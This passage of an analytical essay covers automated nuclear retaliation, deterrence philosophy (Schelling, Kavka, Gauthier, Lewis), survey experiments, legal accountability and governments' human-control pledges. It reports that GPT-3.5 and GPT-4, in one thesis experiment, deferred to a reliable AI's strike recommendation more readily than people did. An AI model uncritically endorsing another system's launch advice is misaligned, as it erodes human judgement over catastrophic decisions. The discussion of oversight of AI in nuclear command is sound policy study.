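In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling observed that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds when the time comes to carry them out. One way a government can make its threats more believable is to remove its own opportunity to change its mind, which political scientists call tying one's hands.

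The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can avoid a crash only by swerving. If both drivers do this, they crash, which is a reason to worry about two rival states that both automate their launch decisions.

Schelling (1980, first published 1960) argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a player can gain by making some of his own possible outcomes worse and none of them better. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to fight. In pure conflict a player tries to hide his strategy, but a player who gives up options in this way needs the other side to know. Because the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, the Americans did not see it as limiting Moscow's choices.

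A government can also falsely claim that it has no choice about launching. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev warned, "Our rockets will fly automatically," according to a passage of *Arms and Influence* quoted by Athenarium. Perimeter came a quarter of a century later, so this was probably a bluff or a figure of speech.

Delegation to officers falls between central control and automation. Under central control, a leader can back down until the last moment. A leader who has given officers the permission and means to launch may be unable to stop them, especially once communications fail, but each officer can still choose not to launch. Automated launch removes that human choice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, quote the political scientist Dan Reiter on why this might make a threat credible: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

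They also point out that people would still have to design the system, switch it on and perhaps refrain from overriding it. A leader who can switch the system off is only weakly committed to launching, but without an off switch he could not stop it after discovering a fault.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling also described a threat that does not require anyone to commit to a launch. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both, the other will not believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat, the danger is real even though neither wants to drown.

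His purest example is a small black box with a roulette wheel inside. The owner tells the Russians that the wheel will spin once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war, and will keep spinning until they meet his demands. He shows them that he cannot stop it. He never has to decide to start a war, so the Russians cannot hope that he will lose his nerve.

The probability has to be low enough to give the enemy time to comply. Schelling mentions a risk of 1 percent a week, which adds up to about 10 percent over ten weeks and 41 percent over a year. He suggests in a footnote that a more automatic device may make the tactic less risky, since an enemy who cannot test the owner's resolve has less reason to hold out.

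This is a serious argument for automation, but it does not fit a retaliation program very well. The black box stops when the enemy complies, but a program that might mistake a power failure for an attack is dangerous for as long as it is on, whatever the enemy does. That danger pressures the enemy only if the state switches the program on in response to aggression and off when the aggression ends.

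Officers create a similar risk without any device. Schelling lists "somebody's panic, madness, or mischief" among the ways a war might start inadvertently, along with false alarms and mechanical failure. An enemy facing Pakistani field commanders or a submarine captain like Savitsky cannot be sure that their governments could restrain them.

### Putin or a computer

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the credibility argument on British voters and members of Parliament (MPs). They asked participants to imagine that in 2030 Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia, a NATO ally that Britain is bound to help defend. In the scenario, Putin had publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

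In the first study, some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's artificial intelligence would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat that left the decision to Putin.

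| Participants | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

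In the first study, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when it was not. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it, depending on the version. For the second study, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might allow an override. The effect on belief remained. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports it as over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000, presumably the second study's.

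The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closer to real decisions, but their answers are puzzling. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, but were less willing to cross the line when a computer was in charge. Perhaps they were less confident in their estimate for the computer and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat came from an unprecedented machine. The study did not test either explanation. Because the group was small, every MP read both versions, in random order. This may have made the purpose of the comparison obvious, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research to defend the design.

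The perceived risk of accidents makes automation look less useful as a threat. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if crossing the line is more dangerous than respecting it. In the first study, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and the perceived risk of accidental use by about 13 points even if NATO did not. Taken at face value, these answers mean that automation increased the danger of crossing the line no more than it increased the danger of staying behind it.

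Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might persuade the target to back down. That would make sense if people expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way, but the scenario included no such promise.

They had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, but they found no significant effect on any of these. One likely reason is that either kind of nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automation could add little.

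The experiments compare Putin with a computer, so they cannot show how people would have reacted if Russian officers had held the authority to launch. They also concern a threat to use nuclear weapons first in order to keep conquered territory. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia itself would be much more believable even without a computer, so automation would add less to its credibility.

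In the scenario, intelligence agencies had already determined whether the system was on. A real government would struggle to prove that its system was on, because it would not share the program's code with an enemy looking for weaknesses, and it would have an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim might be more believable from an autocrat known to distrust his own military, or from a leader who was losing a war. They also argue that a reasonable chance that the system is on might be enough to make an enemy consider backing down.

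### Kavka's paradox

A fully believable threat can still fail to deter an attack. The state, or whoever is left to act for it, must then decide whether to carry out the threat.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail because its rival would learn the truth through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy humanity. Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation and gives four conditions for it:

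- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack.
- That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The harm from the attack and the harm from retaliation are both very large, and retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less.
- If the attack happened, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

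In such a situation, Kavka argues, it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong, which is so familiar that philosophers rarely defend it. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it. But a defender can intend to retaliate without wanting to, because the purpose of the intention is to prevent the attack that would prompt retaliation.

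Other philosophers think that the principle condemns nuclear deterrence. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon (1996) describes the most famous version of this objection, that no truly moral person could understand what retaliation involves and still be ready to do it. The gap between threat and action also arises outside nuclear deterrence. In *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein gives the example of a commander who may threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation, even though carrying it out would ordinarily be wrong.

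Kavka finds a second paradox in the defender's state of mind. A fully rational and morally good leader who sees that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it just by pledging to retaliate. To form that intention, the leader would have to become less rational or less good, for instance by coming to value revenge above innocent lives.

The alternative is to hand the decision to what Kavka calls a "retaliation-agent". He says strategists had considered using people known to be highly motivated to punish the attack, or machines programmed to retaliate automatically. These resemble the delegated officer and the automated launch, except that Kavka's human agent is chosen for vengefulness rather than judgment. A state that picked its officers for vengefulness would make its threat more believable, but those officers might be too angry to question a false alarm. A program could make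 the threat believable without anyone having to become vengeful. The leader would still be responsible, because someone has to switch the program on knowing what it will do.

### Gauthier's two answers

The philosopher David Gauthier at first rejected Kavka's conclusion. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs Gauthier's 1984 argument. Gauthier argues that it is rational to intend to retaliate if that intention gives the best chance of avoiding an attack. The intention works only if it will guide later behaviour, so anyone who accepts that it was rational must also accept that acting on it is rational, provided that nothing has changed except that deterrence has failed. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, took a similar view of morality, arguing that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

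The philosopher Mark Vorobej objected that the best intention changes when the attack arrives. An intention to retaliate may prevent a catastrophe before the attack, but afterwards it can only cause another one, so a rational person would drop it. Someone who knows this in advance cannot sincerely form the intention. MacIntosh concludes that Gauthier's argument fails on its own terms, but he defends retaliation on a different ground. He argues that it may be rational to acquire a real preference for retaliating if having that preference would prevent the attack.

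Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposes that carrying out a commitment is rational only if it leaves a person better off than if they had never made it. A farmer who promises to help a neighbour in return for help with his own harvest passes this test, because he has gained the neighbour's help.

Threats usually fail this test. Suppose the same farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into ruin unless the neighbour helps maintain it, and the neighbour refuses. If the farmer carries out the threat, he loses the lane, which is worse for him than never making the threat and maintaining the lane alone.

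A policy of making threats can be rational even when a single threat is not. A firm that always responds to price cuts may lose money on one occasion but still gain overall because it has deterred many other cuts. But Gauthier excludes what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. Earlier successes, however many, could not make up for that disaster, so a rational person could not sincerely make such a threat.

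This rules out Putin's threat over Estonia more clearly than it rules out a second strike. By attacking a nuclear-armed Britain, Russia would bring an avoidable disaster on itself. A country that has already lost almost everything would do itself little further harm by retaliating, and its policy of retaliation might have kept the peace for decades beforehand. Retaliation might therefore pass Gauthier's test of rationality for a country that cared only about itself. But it would mostly harm people elsewhere, and Gauthier leaves morality out of his essay.

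A program carries out the earlier plan without the reconsideration that Vorobej described, but this does not make the retaliation rational or right. MacIntosh notes that building a machine can be rational even if what it later does is not.

### Might retaliation do some good?

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1984) agrees with Kavka that forming an intention to retaliate and retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. He also accepts that the same person may be a patriot for forming the intention and wicked for being ready to act on it, and he sees no need for a single overall judgment of that person.

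But Lewis thinks the paradox has nothing to do with actual nuclear deterrence, because nobody would know that retaliation was useless. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive or what the enemy still had in reserve. Surrender might be best, but a counterattack might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired, or a limited reply might stop the war before all was lost. Lewis concludes that launching might well be right, as far as any choice could be in such a desperate position.

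Retaliation could also make things worse. Lewis admits that many American missiles might hit empty silos, and that a counterattack could provoke strikes the enemy would otherwise have held back. He claims only that the decision would be a terrible gamble, and that no one could know in advance that retaliating would be pointless revenge.

Lewis extends the argument to the missile crews. They would know even less than the president, but their orders would come from someone with much the same aims who was probably better informed. Obeying would also be their only hope of acting together. He therefore thinks it would be right for them to fire when ordered.

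This reasoning does not apply to an officer who has lost contact with command, because there is no order to obey. The officer would have to make the president's decision knowing only what a missile crew knows, and could not coordinate with other sites. If a surviving leader elsewhere was trying to arrange a ceasefire, ten missiles from one cut-off site might ruin the attempt. The hope of stopping further attacks is therefore a much better reason to launch for a general with a staff and working sensors than for two officers who are cut off.

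The argument gives little support to a program that launches when it detects explosions and lost communications, because neither condition bears on whether retaliation would help. Lewis calls people who would launch whether or not it was right "a danger to mankind" and wants them removed from their posts. He also thinks deterrence does not need them, since a country with an arsenal like America's is frightening enough even if it retaliates only when that might do some good. The 1 percent threshold in the invented example supports the same conclusion. But Lewis was writing about one of the world's two largest arsenals, and a state that expected to have only a few missiles left might be less confident that this would deter an attack.

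### An officer told to judge whether a strike is warranted

An officer told to launch if a strike is "warranted" must judge whether the country has suffered a nuclear attack and, if it has, whether retaliation would be justified. An officer who holds fire because the explosion alarm may be faulty is making the first judgment. Making that judgment is the main reason to have a person there, so nobody who wants to avoid a false launch could call holding fire in this case a failure.

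The harder case is an officer who is sure that the attack was real but still refuses to launch, because launching would only kill civilians in another country. The officer has disobeyed if the orders were to launch once an attack was confirmed, but not if they were to judge whether a strike was warranted. A British submarine commander whose letter left the decision to him could therefore refuse on this ground without disobeying.

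The government that wrote the orders wanted the threat mainly to prevent an attack, and by the time an officer must decide whether to launch, the threat has failed. The government might still have hoped for a launch in that case. On Kavka's account, the officer could be right not to retaliate even if the state was right to make the enemy expect retaliation. Announcing in advance that an officer could be right not to launch would weaken the threat, though the state can keep the orders secret or leave them vague.

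Kavka compares three people who face his paradox. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, one succeeds in becoming vengeful, and one sincerely tries but fails. Kavka suspects we admire the third most. An American launch officer who signed a statement of "unreserved willingness", meant it, and then found it impossible to turn the key would be in much the same position as the third person.

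If Lewis is right, an officer with good evidence that the enemy was preparing a second wave might be justified in launching to prevent it rather than refusing. A state that wants its officers to weigh such evidence has to give them information about the enemy's remaining forces as well as permission to decide. Without that information, an officer could answer the second question with little more than a general opinion of nuclear retaliation. It would be safer for the state to ask only about the evidence of an attack, and to accept that some officers will refuse on moral grounds anyway.

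### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and does not always excuse them for obeying unlawful ones. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, ruled that following a superior's orders was not a complete defence. Under American court-martial rules, obedience is no defence if the accused knew that the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. The same rules generally presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one risks punishment.

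It is unclear when an order for nuclear retaliation would be obviously unlawful. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Retaliation after a decapitation attack is very close to the case the court left open.

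The target also matters, since the laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but allow attacks on military targets such as missile silos if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also forbids attacking civilians in reprisal. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Britain ratified it on the understanding that its new rules apply only to conventional weapons.

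A Minuteman crew cannot tell from its launch order whether the order is lawful, so a duty to refuse unlawful orders means little in practice. The head of Strategic Command would at least be senior enough to ask for the facts.

A Minuteman crew can plead that someone else made the decision to launch, but an officer with delegated judgement, who was free to hold fire, cannot. An honest and reasonable belief that the country was under attack would probably count in the officer's favour if the alarm proved false, but it would not excuse choosing an unlawful target. The leader who delegated the decision could share the blame, since the law can hold commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have foreseen and prevented.

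### Who answers for a program's launch

A court cannot try or punish a program, so responsibility for its launch has to fall on people or on the state.

If the attack was real, responsibility for the retaliation is fairly simple to assign. The leader who switched the program on decided in advance to retaliate, and the people who chose the targets helped determine who would die. If the targets were unlawful, the leader and those people are not excused because no officer was involved at the last step, though the leader may be dead by then.

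A false launch is harder to judge because nobody intended it. Kavka's paper distinguishes between deliberately taking a risk of killing someone and risking that someone will be killed deliberately. A person who drives a patient to hospital at a dangerous speed takes only the first kind of risk, as does a leader who switches on an automated system that might kill by mistake. A leader who gives the decision to a vengeful officer takes the second kind, because the officer may later choose to kill.

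Whether the leader acted reasonably would depend on the danger at the time and on what the engineers had disclosed. If the engineers knew that the telephone line and the explosion alarm shared a power supply and didn't say so, much of the blame would be theirs. If dozens of people had each approved a small part of the system and nobody had seen how the parts could fail together, a criminal court might find no individual guilty, because most serious crimes require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. The state would still be responsible under international law for what its weapons did, whether a person or a machine had launched them.

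Using officers does not entirely remove this problem. An officer who launched because of a convincing false display might be no more guilty than the program's engineers, and the people who built the display would share responsibility in either case. But the officer would be an identifiable person who could have stopped the launch and knew that at the time.

Legal accountability matters more before a launch than after one, when there might be no courts left. An officer about to turn a key has a strong personal reason to check the evidence once more. An engineer who signs a test report years earlier also has a reason to be careful, but cannot check whether an attack is happening when the program launches the missiles.

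## Pledges of human control, and ways to avoid the choice

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. These promises seem to rule out a program that launches weapons by itself, but most are only a sentence long, and differences in their wording matter for a crew cut off from command.

### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, when they told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This covers the warning that reaches a leader as well as the launch. Britain had separately promised in June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the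 Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the texts of the pledges. It records that the Trump administration renewed the American pledge in May 2026, promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). The statement does not cover the warning and analysis that come before the decision.

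Russia told the treaty's 2026 review conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. But in December 2024 it objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), supports Russia's point about the definitions. It found no shared understanding of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". India and Pakistan have made brief statements in favour of human control. The fact sheet lists nothing from Israel or North Korea.

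The US Congress put its own version of the pledge into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which says AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later Congress could change this statement of policy.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and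 North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

A vote against the nuclear resolution is weak evidence that a government plans to automate its launches. The text closely resembles the opposing governments' own promises and mentions some of them approvingly, so these governments may be objecting to supervision by other countries. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) reports that the American delegation voted against a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime".

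Diplomacy has moved slowly since then. UN members held their first meeting devoted to military AI in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

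### Three arrangements that test the wording

Suppose one country's president decides alone whether to launch, but on the advice of software that interprets the sensor data. In a second country, equipment in a bunker like Perimeter's detects explosions and lost contact, and a junior officer then decides whether to launch. In a third, the president switches on a program during a crisis, and the program orders the launch. The table gives a plain reading of what each promise would allow.

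| Promise | President advised by software | Officer in the bunker | Program switched on by a president |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, 2024: human control over the decision | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| US, Britain and France, 2022: human control and involvement in informing and executing the decision | Allowed if people check the warning | Doubtful, since equipment alone checks for an attack | Forbidden |
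| Britain, 2022: human political control | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |
| US law, 2024: positive human actions in executing a president's decision | Allowed | Unclear, since the officer makes the decision | Possibly allowed if crews still turn keys |
| Russia, 2026: human judgement plays a decisive role | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |

The US-China statement does not specify which human must be in control. Wellerstein (2020), a historian of nuclear weapons, observes that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to give a single head of state the authority to order nuclear use, so the two presidents may well have meant central control. But a state could hand the decision to a colonel, or to fifty lieutenants, and still keep it under human control. Eisenhower's advance instructions to his generals would have met the same standard. A government that worries mainly about unauthorised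 launches should therefore be little reassured by a rival's promise to keep humans in control.

Britain's word "political" seems stricter, because a military officer is not a political leader. Yet a British prime minister's letter of last resort can leave the decision to a submarine commander. The government could reply that the prime minister exercises political control by writing the letter. But by that argument, a Soviet leader who activated Perimeter also exercised political control, as would a president who switched on a launch program.

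American law may not rule out the program. Its defenders could argue that the president has already made the decision, as in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, where a president chooses the responses in advance. On that reading, the law requires human action only in carrying out the decision. If the program sent a coded order to Minuteman crews and they turned their keys, humans would have acted at the last step, although nobody had judged whether an attack had taken place. The law also concerns artificial intelligence, and a short list of fixed rules may not qualify as artificial intelligence.

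The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" doesn't fully close this gap. Under that definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if it requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A president who approved a target list in January would arguably have done both before a launch in June. A person is "on the loop" if the weapon can act without them but they can stop it. A program with an off switch would fit that description as long as someone able to use it was alive.

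A better promise would require a human decision and specify when it must be made. A state could promise to launch no weapon unless a named person decides, after the reported attack, that the attack is real and that retaliation should follow. This would rule out automated launch but still allow the officer in the bunker to launch. A state that also wanted central control would have to promise that separately.

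Even a well-drafted promise might not hold. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automation and suggest that it might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. The precedent is less solid than the nickname implies because, according to the best accounts, the Soviet system left the decision with officers. Outsiders' inability to check compliance is a bigger problem. If General Khalin is right that the upgraded Perimeter has both an "automated" and an "automatic" mode, Russia could keep its promise for decades and then break it in a crisis by changing a setting.

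### Is a person who trusts the warning exercising judgement?

The first arrangement, with the president and the software, passes nearly every test in the table, but a president who does whatever the software recommends adds very little. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, raises this problem in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). It says it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they have to rely on them.

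In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026).

A person who relies on a machine can still exercise judgement. Every warning officer since the 1950s has depended on instruments, because nobody can watch a missile leave its silo on the other side of the world. But judgement requires that the person could have good grounds for disagreeing with the machine. That takes information from another source, or at least some knowledge of how the machine fails, and enough time to use it. Petrov had both kinds of knowledge and about 23 minutes. A president with six minutes and a single probability on a screen might have no grounds for disagreeing.

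Two experiments give some idea of how often people stick to their own view. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Those 702 were among the 9,000 people in nine countries whom *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed in 2022.

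Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, was described as either well tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

In the easier trials with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9 percent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

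The cadets got 77 percent of the practice trials right, while the public got 52 percent, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The adjustment for skill should account for part of this. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and cared little whether it was an AI or a human, which is roughly how one would want a missile officer to treat a sensor.

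Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it. The number of trials used to calculate it is almost exactly the number of all easy trials with AI advice. If the figure were right, it would be alarming, because a nuclear crew that rejected a true warning could fail to retaliate.

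The other experiment, done for an undergraduate thesis, came closer to Petrov's situation. In it, 113 people, most without relevant expertise, faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they saw 25 warning indicators and had 1 minute 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what had happened. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI.

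In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without an AI. In the third group, whose AI had made one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, 9.1 percent launched.

These percentages are 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44, so a few different choices would have changed the result considerably. The AI had only the same 25 indicators, so those who followed it trusted its reading over their own. They might have trusted a human adviser with the same record just as much, but no group had one to test this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, took the same test and followed the reliable AI even more readily than people did, so a second program may be a poor check on the first.

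If the result holds for officers, showing them a convincing false alarm in training would be a cheap way to reduce automation bias. The American missile crews Blair described had the opposite training, in which every exercise ended in a launch order. But too many false alarms might teach a crew to dismiss a real warning, and the thesis gives little idea of how many is too many.

Participants in both studies could look at the evidence themselves, but an officer in a Perimeter-type bunker might see only the equipment's conclusion, and training cannot replace the missing evidence.

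### Ways to avoid the choice

A state has much less need for a trusted officer or a launch program if a legitimate leader can still order a launch after an attack. Governments have mostly tried to ensure this by building communications that survive, including airborne command posts and buried bunkers. These systems are expensive, and more links mean more equipment that can fail and more readings that can conflict. Sharing networks with conventional forces saves money, and Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear and conventional networks. He warns that a cyberattack meant to disrupt a conventional war could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. Separate networks would reduce that risk, but the state would have to pay for both.

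Even if communications survive an attack, nobody can order a launch if everyone with the authority to do so is dead. Feaver and Geers's criticism of the American line of succession points towards a short list of successors who have practised the job and stay apart from one another. The list would need a clear rule about who is in charge when a missing leader regains contact. Britain already has part of this arrangement, since the prime minister chooses deputies for the purpose. The drawback is that more people can order a launch, and each of them has to spend time on drills for a war that will probably never happen. An autocrat may find this measure the hardest to accept, because a named successor with access to nuclear weapons is a dangerous rival.

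Submarines make the launch decision less urgent. Depp and Scharre would rely on a stronger submarine-based second strike instead of faster decisions. But submarines are expensive, and a country that can keep only one at sea would lose its second strike if an enemy found it. Kimball expects AI to make nuclear forces easier to track, both at sea and on land, and fears that this could weaken confidence in retaliation. If no leader ever makes contact, submarines only postpone the decision.

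Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Waiting could make a mistaken launch much less likely. In the invented example with a shared power supply, if the line came back during an hour's wait, the chance that the attack was real fell from 30 percent to about 1 percent. But if the attack were real, weapons would be destroyed during the wait, and this would hurt countries with small arsenals most. If 15 percent of missiles survived, the share that one Soviet document assumed for mobile launchers, a country with 1,000 missiles would have 150 left to retaliate with, and a country with 20 would have three.

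The order in which a state adopts these measures matters too. A promise to wait gives an attacker more time to kill the leaders, so a government that gave up prompt retaliation before protecting its command system might feel more need for predelegation or a launch program.

Kimball's most specific proposal is for "firebreaks" in the command system. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and militaries would not use AI to choose nuclear targets. This would prohibit Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. It would also affect a modernised Perimeter if AI interpreted the readings that release authority to the bunker. A firebreak would slow the response because a person would have to pass the warning on, and after a decapitation attack there might be nobody left to do it. It therefore works best in a state that can already safely wait before responding.

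The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It argues that AI makes these reviews more urgent because earlier ones could assume that equipment would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. It adds that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

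Such a review could make false signs of attack rarer, though it would not decide who launches when command is cut off. A reviewer with several months and a wiring diagram could have discovered that Omaha's supposedly separate lines all ran through one relay station, which General Power could not have found out in four minutes. Reviewers can still miss faults that nobody has imagined, and a clean report might make officers trust their screens too much. Reviewers would also need access to some of a country's most closely guarded secrets. Because their report would show an enemy the country's weak points, a government would probably keep the findings secret, and other countries would have to take its word that it had fixed anything.
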